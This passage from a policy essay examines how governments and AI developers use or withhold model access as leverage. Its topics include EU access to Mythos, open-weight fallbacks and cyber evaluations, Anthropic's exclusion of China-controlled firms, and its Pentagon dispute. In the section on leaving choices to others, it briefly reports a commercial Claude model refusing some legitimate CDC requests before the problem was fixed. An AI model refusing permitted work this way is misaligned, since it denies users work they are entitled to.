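
A contract can require a developer to give notice before ending a service, or to help the customer move to another, but it cannot override an order from the developer's home state.

The European Union tried to negotiate access in 2026. In early May, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the European Commission access to a model that could find software flaws. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, made the offer in a letter that month, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Despite the article's headline, the offer was still under discussion. ENISA later received OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according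 to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

Access to Mythos took longer. Anthropic promised it in early June, just before the American order, and on 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that the two sides had spent months negotiating how far the agency could use the model. ENISA did not get access to the newer Mythos 5.1.

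The US controls were in force for only 18 days of those three months. Most of the remaining delay probably came from the negotiations and from Anthropic's talks with Washington about which foreign partners could have the model. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, complains that ENISA had to spend weeks petitioning a private American company to see a threat to Europe's own infrastructure.

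In May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once its new powers under the AI Act took effect in August, the Commission would use them to "ensure" access to Mythos if needed. But those powers are for checking whether a model complies with the Act, not for using it to search European hospitals' software for flaws. They also bind only the developer, so if the US government forbade Anthropic to give access and the Commission demanded it, the company would have to disobey one of them or leave the European market.

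Almost no formal rules or commitments stop the home state from cutting off access. G7 leaders discussed a trusted-partner scheme in June, but it produced no firm commitment, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls. The Lowy Institute suggests a global AI treaty that would also share the profits from AI, but accepts that no authority above states could enforce such a treaty.

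Woodward and Rogoyski want more modest assurances, like those countries already negotiate for energy and defence supplies: published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies. Consultation may be the most useful of these. Trade agreements usually let a government override its promises for national security, the reason Washington gave in June, so a promised exemption might fail when an ally most needed it. A promise of a few days' warning constrains the home state much less, so that state is more likely to keep it, and a hospital could use those days to switch models.

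Self-interest also restrains the United States, because its developers earn a growing share of their income abroad, though this did not prevent the June order. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that dependent countries could bargain with their own strengths, such as the Dutch company ASML's lead in the machines that make advanced chips. Such leverage might deter a long cutoff but is less useful in a short one, because halting sales of new machines would take months to affect American AI, while Anthropic took its models offline within hours.

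### Running models at home

A domestic data centre protects a country from losing access to servers abroad, but someone still has to supply a model. An American developer would have to export a copy of its weights, and US export law covers copies much more clearly than ordinary use. China's draft controls would restrict copies of its most advanced closed models. A developer may also refuse to provide a copy, since a thief who got into the data centre could steal its most valuable product.

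If the copy does arrive, how well it protects the government depends on who runs the machines. The US government can order an American cloud company to stop serving a model in Frankfurt, but it would have a much harder time stopping a German ministry that held the weights on its own computers. Even then, the ministry might not be allowed to share the weights, because the June letter also required a licence for transfers within a foreign country.

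Many national AI projects still rely on foreign partners. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70% of sovereign AI projects had a foreign partner and four-fifths of those partners were American. According to the index, data centres built through such projects mostly move a country's dependence from one part of the American technology industry to another. But chips that a country already owns keep working if the United States stops selling new ones, so the country would have years to adjust instead of hours.

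The estimate of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars looks reasonable for a small system. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski put a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that price, 64 chips cost about $2 million to $3 million, and $100 million would buy 30 to 50 such sets. A small buyer would pay more per chip and also need electricity and staff.

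That could serve security agencies and key ministries, but not a whole economy. Companies would need their own fallbacks. Woodward and Rogoyski advise them to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, plus an open-weight model. In practice the second country is China, so a defence contractor would have to rely on the open-weight model, run on its own machines. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend practising the switch regularly, which is sensible because software built around one model often needs changes to work with another.

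### How good is an open-weight fallback?

The answer depends on the task, and security work is among the hardest. In the July test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the open-weight model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete all the steps.

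| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Leading US closed models | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 (open weights, July 2026) | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 (best open-weight model for cyber tasks in June 2026) | 11 |

The testers gave the models initial access to a network with a deliberate route through it and nobody defending it, so the results exaggerate what any of these models could do against a well-guarded company. The results are still useful for comparing the models. Defenders also need many of the same skills to find weaknesses before criminals do.

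Open-weight models have become much better since then. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so a government that lost Mythos 5 in June could have run a model of similar ability on its own machines about five months later, without US permission.

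But the best closed models had moved on by then. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail them vary with the tasks and the date:

| Estimate | Tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Cybersecurity | Broadly unchanged since July |
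| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

The October figure comes from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, who warn that some of the underlying scores rest on only a few tests. The most recent general estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), compares each open-weight model with the first public closed model to reach its score on a common index. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so a country that distrusted Chinese models could use Ergo and be roughly three months further behind.

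Open models that lag the frontier by three to six months are good enough for much everyday work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and office tasks that Anthropic made its money from. By contrast, it says that nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 for valuable work.

A stored copy protects much better against a short cutoff than a long one, because it falls further behind over time. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind 29 days later. That hardly matters in a cutoff as short as the one in June. After a year, the same copy would be well over a year behind, unless a new open-weight model had replaced it.

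An open-weight fallback also depends on decisions by foreign companies and governments. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attack code before releasing the weights. That was a responsible choice, but it shows that a developer can decide which abilities a fallback has. Beijing could stop the release of later models. Washington could also discourage allies from using Chinese models, although *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) reports that by September the US government had debated a ban on open models and decided against it.

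During that debate, Microsoft, Nvidia, Mistral and others signed a joint statement defending open weights. They argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. OpenAI and Anthropic pressed officials in the opposite direction that week, and both sides had commercial reasons to do so. Woodward and Rogoyski advise downloading the weights now and owning enough machines to run them, because a government can close a download site or a hosting service as easily as an API.

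### Pooled and national development

A country that trained its own frontier models would no longer need a foreign developer's permission to use one, but few countries could afford it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of a final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion. These are outside estimates and could be far off, but even a tenth of that would strain a small country's budget.

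Reproducing an older model is much easier. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost less than $10 million to reproduce in 2026. Switzerland has taken this approach. According to Mozilla, a public consortium there trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and training code. Such a model can serve local languages and public services, and no foreign government can withdraw it, but it does little to replace Mythos.

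Countries can share these costs by pooling computing power. After the June order, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU combine its computing power with that of Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, Nolan reports. The EU already plans four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 AI chips. Five would have about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the 550,000 at Colossus 2, a single site run by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The EU would also have to import the chips and pay about twice as much as Americans do for industrial electricity.

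Announcements are often much larger than what governments have built or paid for:

| Programme | Announced or planned | Delivered by mid-2026, or still unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| UK | £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030; a £1.1 billion hardware plan that includes a £750 million supercomputer, also for 2030 | Public AI computing capacity grew about tenfold in a year |
| EU | €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software | The Commission had not confirmed who would pay |
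| India | Public support for models in Indian languages | Models in use in health and education, and a supercomputer with Emirati money and American chips |
| United Arab Emirates | A five-gigawatt AI campus | About $148 billion reportedly invested at home and abroad since early 2024 |
| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion for data centres and Arabic models | Woodward and Rogoyski see a risk that it will not deliver |

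The June order caused few of these commitments. The EU's package came before it, as did Britain's £500 million fund for domestic AI firms, which opened in April. Britain published its hardware plan in June, but a plan of that size takes more than a few weeks to prepare. President Macron promised more money for French AI after the order, but so far this is only a promise.

Even if the EU raises all €422 billion (about $490 billion), the money will average $49 billion a year, about a sixth of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. Nolan reports that the proposed rules would require only about 10% of public cloud contracts to meet a strong European standard. Sandra Wachter of Oxford University told her that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models, and questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points was worth the cost of a race. She is probably right for most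 public services. Security agencies have a better reason to want the newest models. A European attempt to build one would take years and might fail, so these agencies will need access to American models in the meantime.

### How substitutes weaken the next threat

A fallback can make a threat fail even if it is less capable than frontier AI. In the invented example used earlier, a cutoff would cost the government €1.5 billion, and the policy at stake is worth €1 billion to it. A fallback that recovers just over a third of the loss would bring the cost of a cutoff below the value of the policy, which is enough for the government to refuse, however credible the threat.

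A similar calculation gives a rough estimate of a fallback's value. Suppose the chance of such a cutoff is 10% a year and a state-run system would recover a fifth of the loss, because it serves only public bodies. The system would then save an expected €30 million a year (0.1 × 0.2 × €1.5 billion). Over five years, that would roughly pay for a €150 million system, before electricity and staff. On economic grounds alone, Woodward and Rogoyski's domestic data centres are a reasonable purchase, but not clearly a bargain. The case is stronger if they protect a power grid or help the government refuse a demand.

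Cutoffs encourage governments and companies to buy this kind of insurance, so using the threat tends to weaken it. Open-weight models, the main substitute, would have improved even without the June order, since Moonshot released Kimi K3 only five weeks later and must have been working on it for months. But a cutoff can give people outside China a reason to install these models and practise using them. That incentive may fade once access returns, and access to Fable 5 returned within three weeks.

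Some substitutes take years to build, and the threat of a cutoff still works until they are ready. Britain's new supercomputer is due in 2030, the EU hopes to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years, and Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, took almost 15 years. During that time the best closed models will also improve and companies may give them more work, so the loss from a cutoff could grow even as the substitutes get better.

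The leverage from a cutoff is likely to fade first in ordinary office work and programming, where a model three months behind the newest is often good enough. It should last longest in work such as finding software flaws before attackers do, where the newest models are most valuable and governments are among the main customers.

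## When should a developer withhold its models from a country?

The longest-running example is China. OpenAI's services were already officially unavailable in mainland China and Hong Kong in 2024. But Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that people there used ChatGPT through VPNs and other companies' apps, and that software developers reached the API through servers abroad. That June, OpenAI told developers in China that it would start blocking this API traffic in July.

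OpenAI said only that it was taking "additional steps" against traffic from places it did not support (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). GZERO Media noted that the company gave no specific reason and that neither Washington nor Beijing had forced it to act. China already blocked the ChatGPT app, so the change mainly hurt companies that had built products on OpenAI's models.

Anthropic was more open about its reasons in September 2025, when it closed its services to companies majority-owned by firms from unsupported regions. It argued that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or help the intelligence services, regardless of where the company operates or what its staff want. Such a company might use Claude to build tools for the military, or train a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic also objected that these companies could use Claude to compete with American and allied firms, which is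 a commercial concern as well as a security one.

Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). A company willing to give up that much probably believes at least some of its stated reasons for the ban, though Anthropic would also benefit from weaker Chinese competitors.

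Neither company asked Beijing to change a policy, so these were not attempts at leverage. The success of Anthropic's rule depends on how much capability it keeps from China's armed forces, intelligence services and AI developers.

### Results of excluding China

Many people in China kept using the excluded models. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, became popular there despite the restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026). If Anthropic is right that DeepSeek and others distilled its models, that shows both why it wanted the exclusion and how poorly the exclusion kept users out.

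In March 2026 Anthropic tried a more intrusive method. Without telling users, it added code to Claude Code that could detect whether they were in China or linked to a Chinese AI laboratory. After a developer found the code, Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar said it was an experiment to stop unauthorised resellers and distillation. Shihipar added that the company had since introduced stronger protections and had been planning to remove the code, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Prohibits Employees from Using Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026).

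Alibaba then put Claude Code on its list of "high-risk" software (Shen, 2026, *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*). It banned employees from using the tool at work from 10 July and told them to use its own product, Qoder.

Alibaba's ban suggests that its staff could still get Claude, even though Anthropic's rules already excluded the company. The ban may also have done more than Anthropic's checks to end Claude's use there, since an employer can see what its staff install. But Anthropic lost trust through the experiment. Programmers give a coding tool access to valuable files, and a hidden check for one nationality makes people of every nationality wonder what else the tool contains. Anthropic could have announced the check in its terms of service, though resellers would then have found it easier to evade.

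Chinese developers used the exclusion to win customers. When OpenAI announced its block in 2024, Alibaba and Zhipu posted notices inviting programmers to switch to their models. Two years later Zhipu, by then also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2, which came close to the leading American models at a much lower price. *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (The News International, 2026) reported that some American companies had begun using Chinese models to save money.

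OpenAI deserves little of the credit for Zhipu's progress, because Chinese law already kept foreign chatbots away from the public and Chinese developers would have wanted their own models anyway. But the block did remove a strong competitor from the remaining business of selling model access to Chinese software companies.

The exclusion has probably reduced heavy use more than light use. A programmer needs one account, while a company that wants millions of answers needs thousands and has to keep replacing them. That is a useful obstacle to distillation. The exclusion's effect on the Chinese military is much harder to judge, because an army can use a domestic model a few months behind the frontier for most purposes, and the public evidence does not show what the Chinese military tried to do with American models.

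### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic has also refused to let its own government use Claude for certain purposes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that both sides accept.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used the model.

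In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on its use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

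On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with any agency or military contractor. Or the government might force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

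Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation, which the Pentagon formalised in early March under two laws. Here the government was the one using a cutoff as leverage, threatening to close a market to a company unless the company changed its terms. The threat failed, although Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

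Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, and they disagreed:

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law in question | An older law on military purchasing | A broader 2018 law on security risks in federal purchasing |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the government, by two judges to one |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No. Nothing suggested that it would sabotage its model | Yes. A supplier can be a risk without bad motives |
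| Did the government punish Anthropic for its opinions? | Yes, unlawfully | No. It excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |

The district court also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

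The appeals court's reasoning matters for any developer that limits how customers use its models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority treated the way Anthropic shapes Claude as manipulation that could deny the military a function it needs. Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". The judges answered that the Pentagon would need new versions, and that Anthropic decides through training how each one behaves.

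Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or receive the same label. Henderson has the better argument, because a supplier that states its limits before signing lets the military buy from someone else, whereas a saboteur hides them. The majority is right that an army cannot rely on a model that might refuse an order in combat, but that is a reason to choose a different supplier.

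### Arguments for withholding

The security argument for withholding a model is that a developer cannot take a capability back. If a hostile intelligence service uses a model to find flaws in a power grid's software, it will still know about them after the developer closes its account. The developer may also discover a dangerous ability months before any government has a rule about it. Anthropic holds this view, and Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* cites a similar argument from the Center for a New American Security, that China's Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". If so, screening individual Chinese customers achieves little, because the state can make any of them share what they have.

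But the security argument works only where the model offers something the hostile state cannot easily get elsewhere, as the newest models for finding software flaws do. Refusing a Chinese retailer a model that writes product descriptions does not deprive the Chinese army of anything. The argument is therefore much stronger for withholding particular models or functions than for cutting a country off entirely.

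A second argument, about complicity, does not depend on that kind of effect. A company that sells secret police a tool for tracking dissidents shares responsibility for the arrests, even if the police could have bought a similar tool elsewhere. Google gave a related reason when it stopped censoring its Chinese search site in 2010. Anthropic applied the idea to its own government when it said it "cannot in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms. A group of Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) filed a brief supporting the company.

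Refusing to take part may leave the dissidents no safer, because another supplier can step in. Defenders of the complicity argument can accept this, since people generally do not think a crime becomes acceptable because someone else would have committed it. But they cannot easily justify withdrawing from the whole population. A dissident may use the same chatbot to translate foreign news or learn how to encrypt messages, and the company is not complicit in repression when it answers them. The argument supports refusing to serve the security services, and perhaps refusing to build a censored version.

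Some people would have developers withdraw models for a different reason, to press governments for better laws. The best case for doing so concerns safety rules. A careful developer that tests its models for months loses customers to a careless one, so it may want a law that binds both. It could refuse to sell its best model in a country until the country passes one. Refusing would cost the developer money, which would give officials more reason to believe its warnings than lobbying alone would.

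None of the companies in earlier sections that withdrew or threatened to withdraw was seeking stricter AI safety rules. Most wanted lighter ones, as OpenAI did when its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked of leaving the EU in 2023. Amodei has asked for stricter law, but only by arguing for it in the essay that Rozenshtein discusses.

The strategy could also backfire, because if the careful developer leaves, the country's users move to the careless one and are less safe until the law changes. The developer may also sincerely mistake rules that its rivals would find hard to meet for good safety rules. Withholding a model would be easier to justify if the missing rule were what made the model dangerous in that country, which would not be true of a demand for a lower corporate tax. For example, a developer might withhold a model that finds software flaws until the country has an authority that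 can receive reports of them and warn hospitals.

### Arguments for leaving the choice to others

American officials and their supporters argue that elected governments should make these decisions. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that control over the military belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026) is more moderate in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over how the armed forces lawfully use a tool they depend on.

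Fried develops the argument furthest. People disagree about what counts as a weapon, or when a human is really "in the loop", and democracies normally leave such questions to legislatures, courts and commanders. If developers answered them differently, a military operation could comply with one supplier's terms and break another's. A company that could suspend its service in a crisis would also have something like a veto over the state. Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI, which Fried discusses, rejects the idea that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern". At the encyclical's presentation, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said that developers cannot set the ethical limits of their systems alone, because they are influenced by competition and money.

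These are good reasons to distrust a company's judgement, but they apply less strongly to the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic could not switch off the military's copy of Claude, and it offered to help the Pentagon replace it. Unwanted refusals were a real risk. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, before Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But a buyer can test for such refusals. When the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses", it was asking for a contract term, and no elected legislature had required Anthropic to supply surveillance tools.

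If developers should leave such choices to elected governments, OpenAI and Anthropic should perhaps have served China until Congress told them to stop. Few defenders of the Pentagon's position seem likely to want that. They could reply that a company may always be more cautious than the law requires towards a foreign rival but must defer to its own government. That view is coherent, but it rests more on loyalty to one's country than on democracy. It gives British or Brazilian users little reason to accept it, since they did not elect the US government.

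The case for keeping access open starts with those users. Most people in a badly governed country have no part in its government's decisions, and they need help with schoolwork, medical questions and small businesses as much as anyone else. Cutting them off punishes them for living under that government, while officials can usually get access another way. Italy's deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, made a version of this argument during the ChatGPT block, and the security experts who opposed the June 2026 order made a similar one on behalf of people who defend software against attacks. They were objecting to cutoffs that governments had imposed, but the argument applies equally to a company's own decision.

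This is the strongest objection to excluding a whole population. It is much weaker against restrictions on a few dangerous models, because ordinary people lose little when a developer refuses to release a tool for breaking into networks. It also assumes that access benefits the public overall. If a government required a chatbot to report its users to the police, keeping the service open could harm those users.

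### Declining a market and pressing a government

A company may leave a country because it will not operate under a law, or because it wants the law changed. Users may lose just as much either way. But a company that wants the law changed gains only if the government gives way, and it relies on the harm to users to bring that about. Unlike a company that only wants to leave, it therefore has a reason to make the harm worse, for example by leaving without warning or when people badly need the service.

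The law usually lets a firm choose its markets, and defenders of the second company can compare it to a bakery that says it will close if the rent goes up, which nobody calls blackmail. Denying developers that choice would often be worse. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows how a state might force a developer to supply what the developer thinks is dangerous. But a legal right to leave does not make every way of leaving fair. A developer that has spent years encouraging hospitals to build on its model owes them time to switch, an obligation it would not have if it had never entered the country. The bakery comparison also gets weaker when there are fewer alternatives. If only one company has an adequate model for some critical task, a country cannot ignore its threat to leave the way a town with ten bakeries can ignore a threat from one of them.

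It also matters whether the law was made democratically. In a democracy, voters can remove the politicians responsible, and the company can argue its case in public, lobby and go to court like anyone else. Threatening to withdraw a service that millions of people use gives the company influence that no voter has. Pressing a dictatorship to repeal a censorship law doesn't override a democratic decision, because the public never consented to the law.

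Pressure tends to work least well against the governments that are easiest to justify pressuring. In the research described earlier, sanctions succeeded far less often against antagonistic governments than against friendly ones, and Google's withdrawal from Chinese search won no concession. A company that withholds its models to pressure a dictatorship may therefore hurt people who cannot vote and are unlikely to benefit from the pressure.

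Democracies can also pass laws that harm people who have no vote there. Britain's reported first order to Apple covered iCloud users worldwide, including people in the United States and Kenya who could not vote in British elections. Apple had a better claim to resist the part of the order that covered foreign users than the part that covered British users. A company also has a better claim to resist a law that threatens a minority's basic rights, although companies usually notice threats to their profits more readily than threats to those rights.

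### Six tests

A developer can ask six questions before it withholds or withdraws a model:

- **Purpose:** Would it do so even if the government were certain not to change anything?
- **Likely effect:** Will it stop the people who would cause the harm, or will they find a substitute while others bear the loss?
- **Narrower alternatives:** Could it refuse a particular use, customer or model?
- **Notice:** Will existing users have time to switch?
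- **Humanitarian exceptions:** Can hospitals, aid organisations and similar users keep access?
- **Conditions for return:** Has it said what would restore the service?

A developer cannot always pass all six tests. Giving notice to a hostile intelligence service gives it time to extract as much as it can before the deadline, and resellers will pose as hospitals if hospitals are exempt. The tests should be stricter when a developer is pressuring a democracy than when it is trying to stop an attack.

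Three cases compare as follows:

| Test | Anthropic's rule on Chinese-owned companies, 2025 | Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon, 2026 | Meta's multimodal Llama models in the EU, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Security, with a commercial benefit | Avoiding unsafe or repressive uses | Avoiding legal risk, and possibly pressure |
| Likely effect | Makes large-scale use harder, but leaks | Keeps Claude out of two uses, though the Pentagon has other suppliers | Deters companies, but individuals can download the models |
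| Narrower alternatives | Could have covered only advanced models, AI developers and military suppliers | Already narrow | Kept text-only models available |
| Notice | None mentioned in the announcement | Months of talks and an offer to help with the switch | Less necessary, as nobody lost an existing model |
| Humanitarian exceptions | None mentioned in the announcement | Not needed, as other uses could continue | Europeans could use products that others had built |
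| Conditions for return | A change of ownership | More reliable AI might justify autonomous weapons; less clear for surveillance | More predictable regulation, without specific terms |

Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon is the best justified of these cases. It covered two uses and left the military free to use Claude for almost everything else or to buy another model. Its weakness is that it will probably have little effect, because a supplier without those limits can take over the work. That matters less if the developer's purpose is to avoid complicity.

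The rule on Chinese-owned companies is justified for AI developers, military suppliers and the most capable models, but it is hard to justify for a Chinese-owned hotel in Portugal that wants a chatbot to answer guests. Anthropic could reply that it cannot reliably tell harmless customers from those that would pass on their access, and its experience with resellers supports this. It could still offer companies like the hotel an older model, which would give a hostile state little beyond what it could already download from a Chinese developer.

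Meta's decision to withhold its models from the EU was reasonable as legal caution, since regulators had just made the company pause its plan to train on Europeans' posts. It would work badly as pressure on the EU, because a democratic government cannot tell from a demand for a more "predictable" environment which rule to change or when the models would arrive. Meta could have avoided this problem by naming the legal question it needed answered and promising to release the models once regulators answered it.
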